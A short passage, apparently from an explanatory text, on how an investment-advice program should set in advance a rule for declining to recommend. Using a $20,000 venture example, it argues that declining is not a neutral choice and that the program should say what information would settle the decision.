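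The code should also include the rule for when the program declines to make a recommendation, and the investor should set that rule before seeing the answer. For example, the program could decline whenever a plausible change in an assumed number would make its recommendation more than $500 worse than another option. Under this rule, it would decline to choose between investing $8,000 and investing nothing, because either choice could be about $1,700 worse than the other. It would recommend investing $4,000 if that were an option.

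If the program declines to answer here, the $20,000 stays in the bank, which is one of the two options. The program therefore shouldn't present declining as neutral, even though declining does no harm on an exam question. It should say what would settle the decision, which in this case is whether ventures like the friend's succeed clearly more or clearly less often than 60% of the time.
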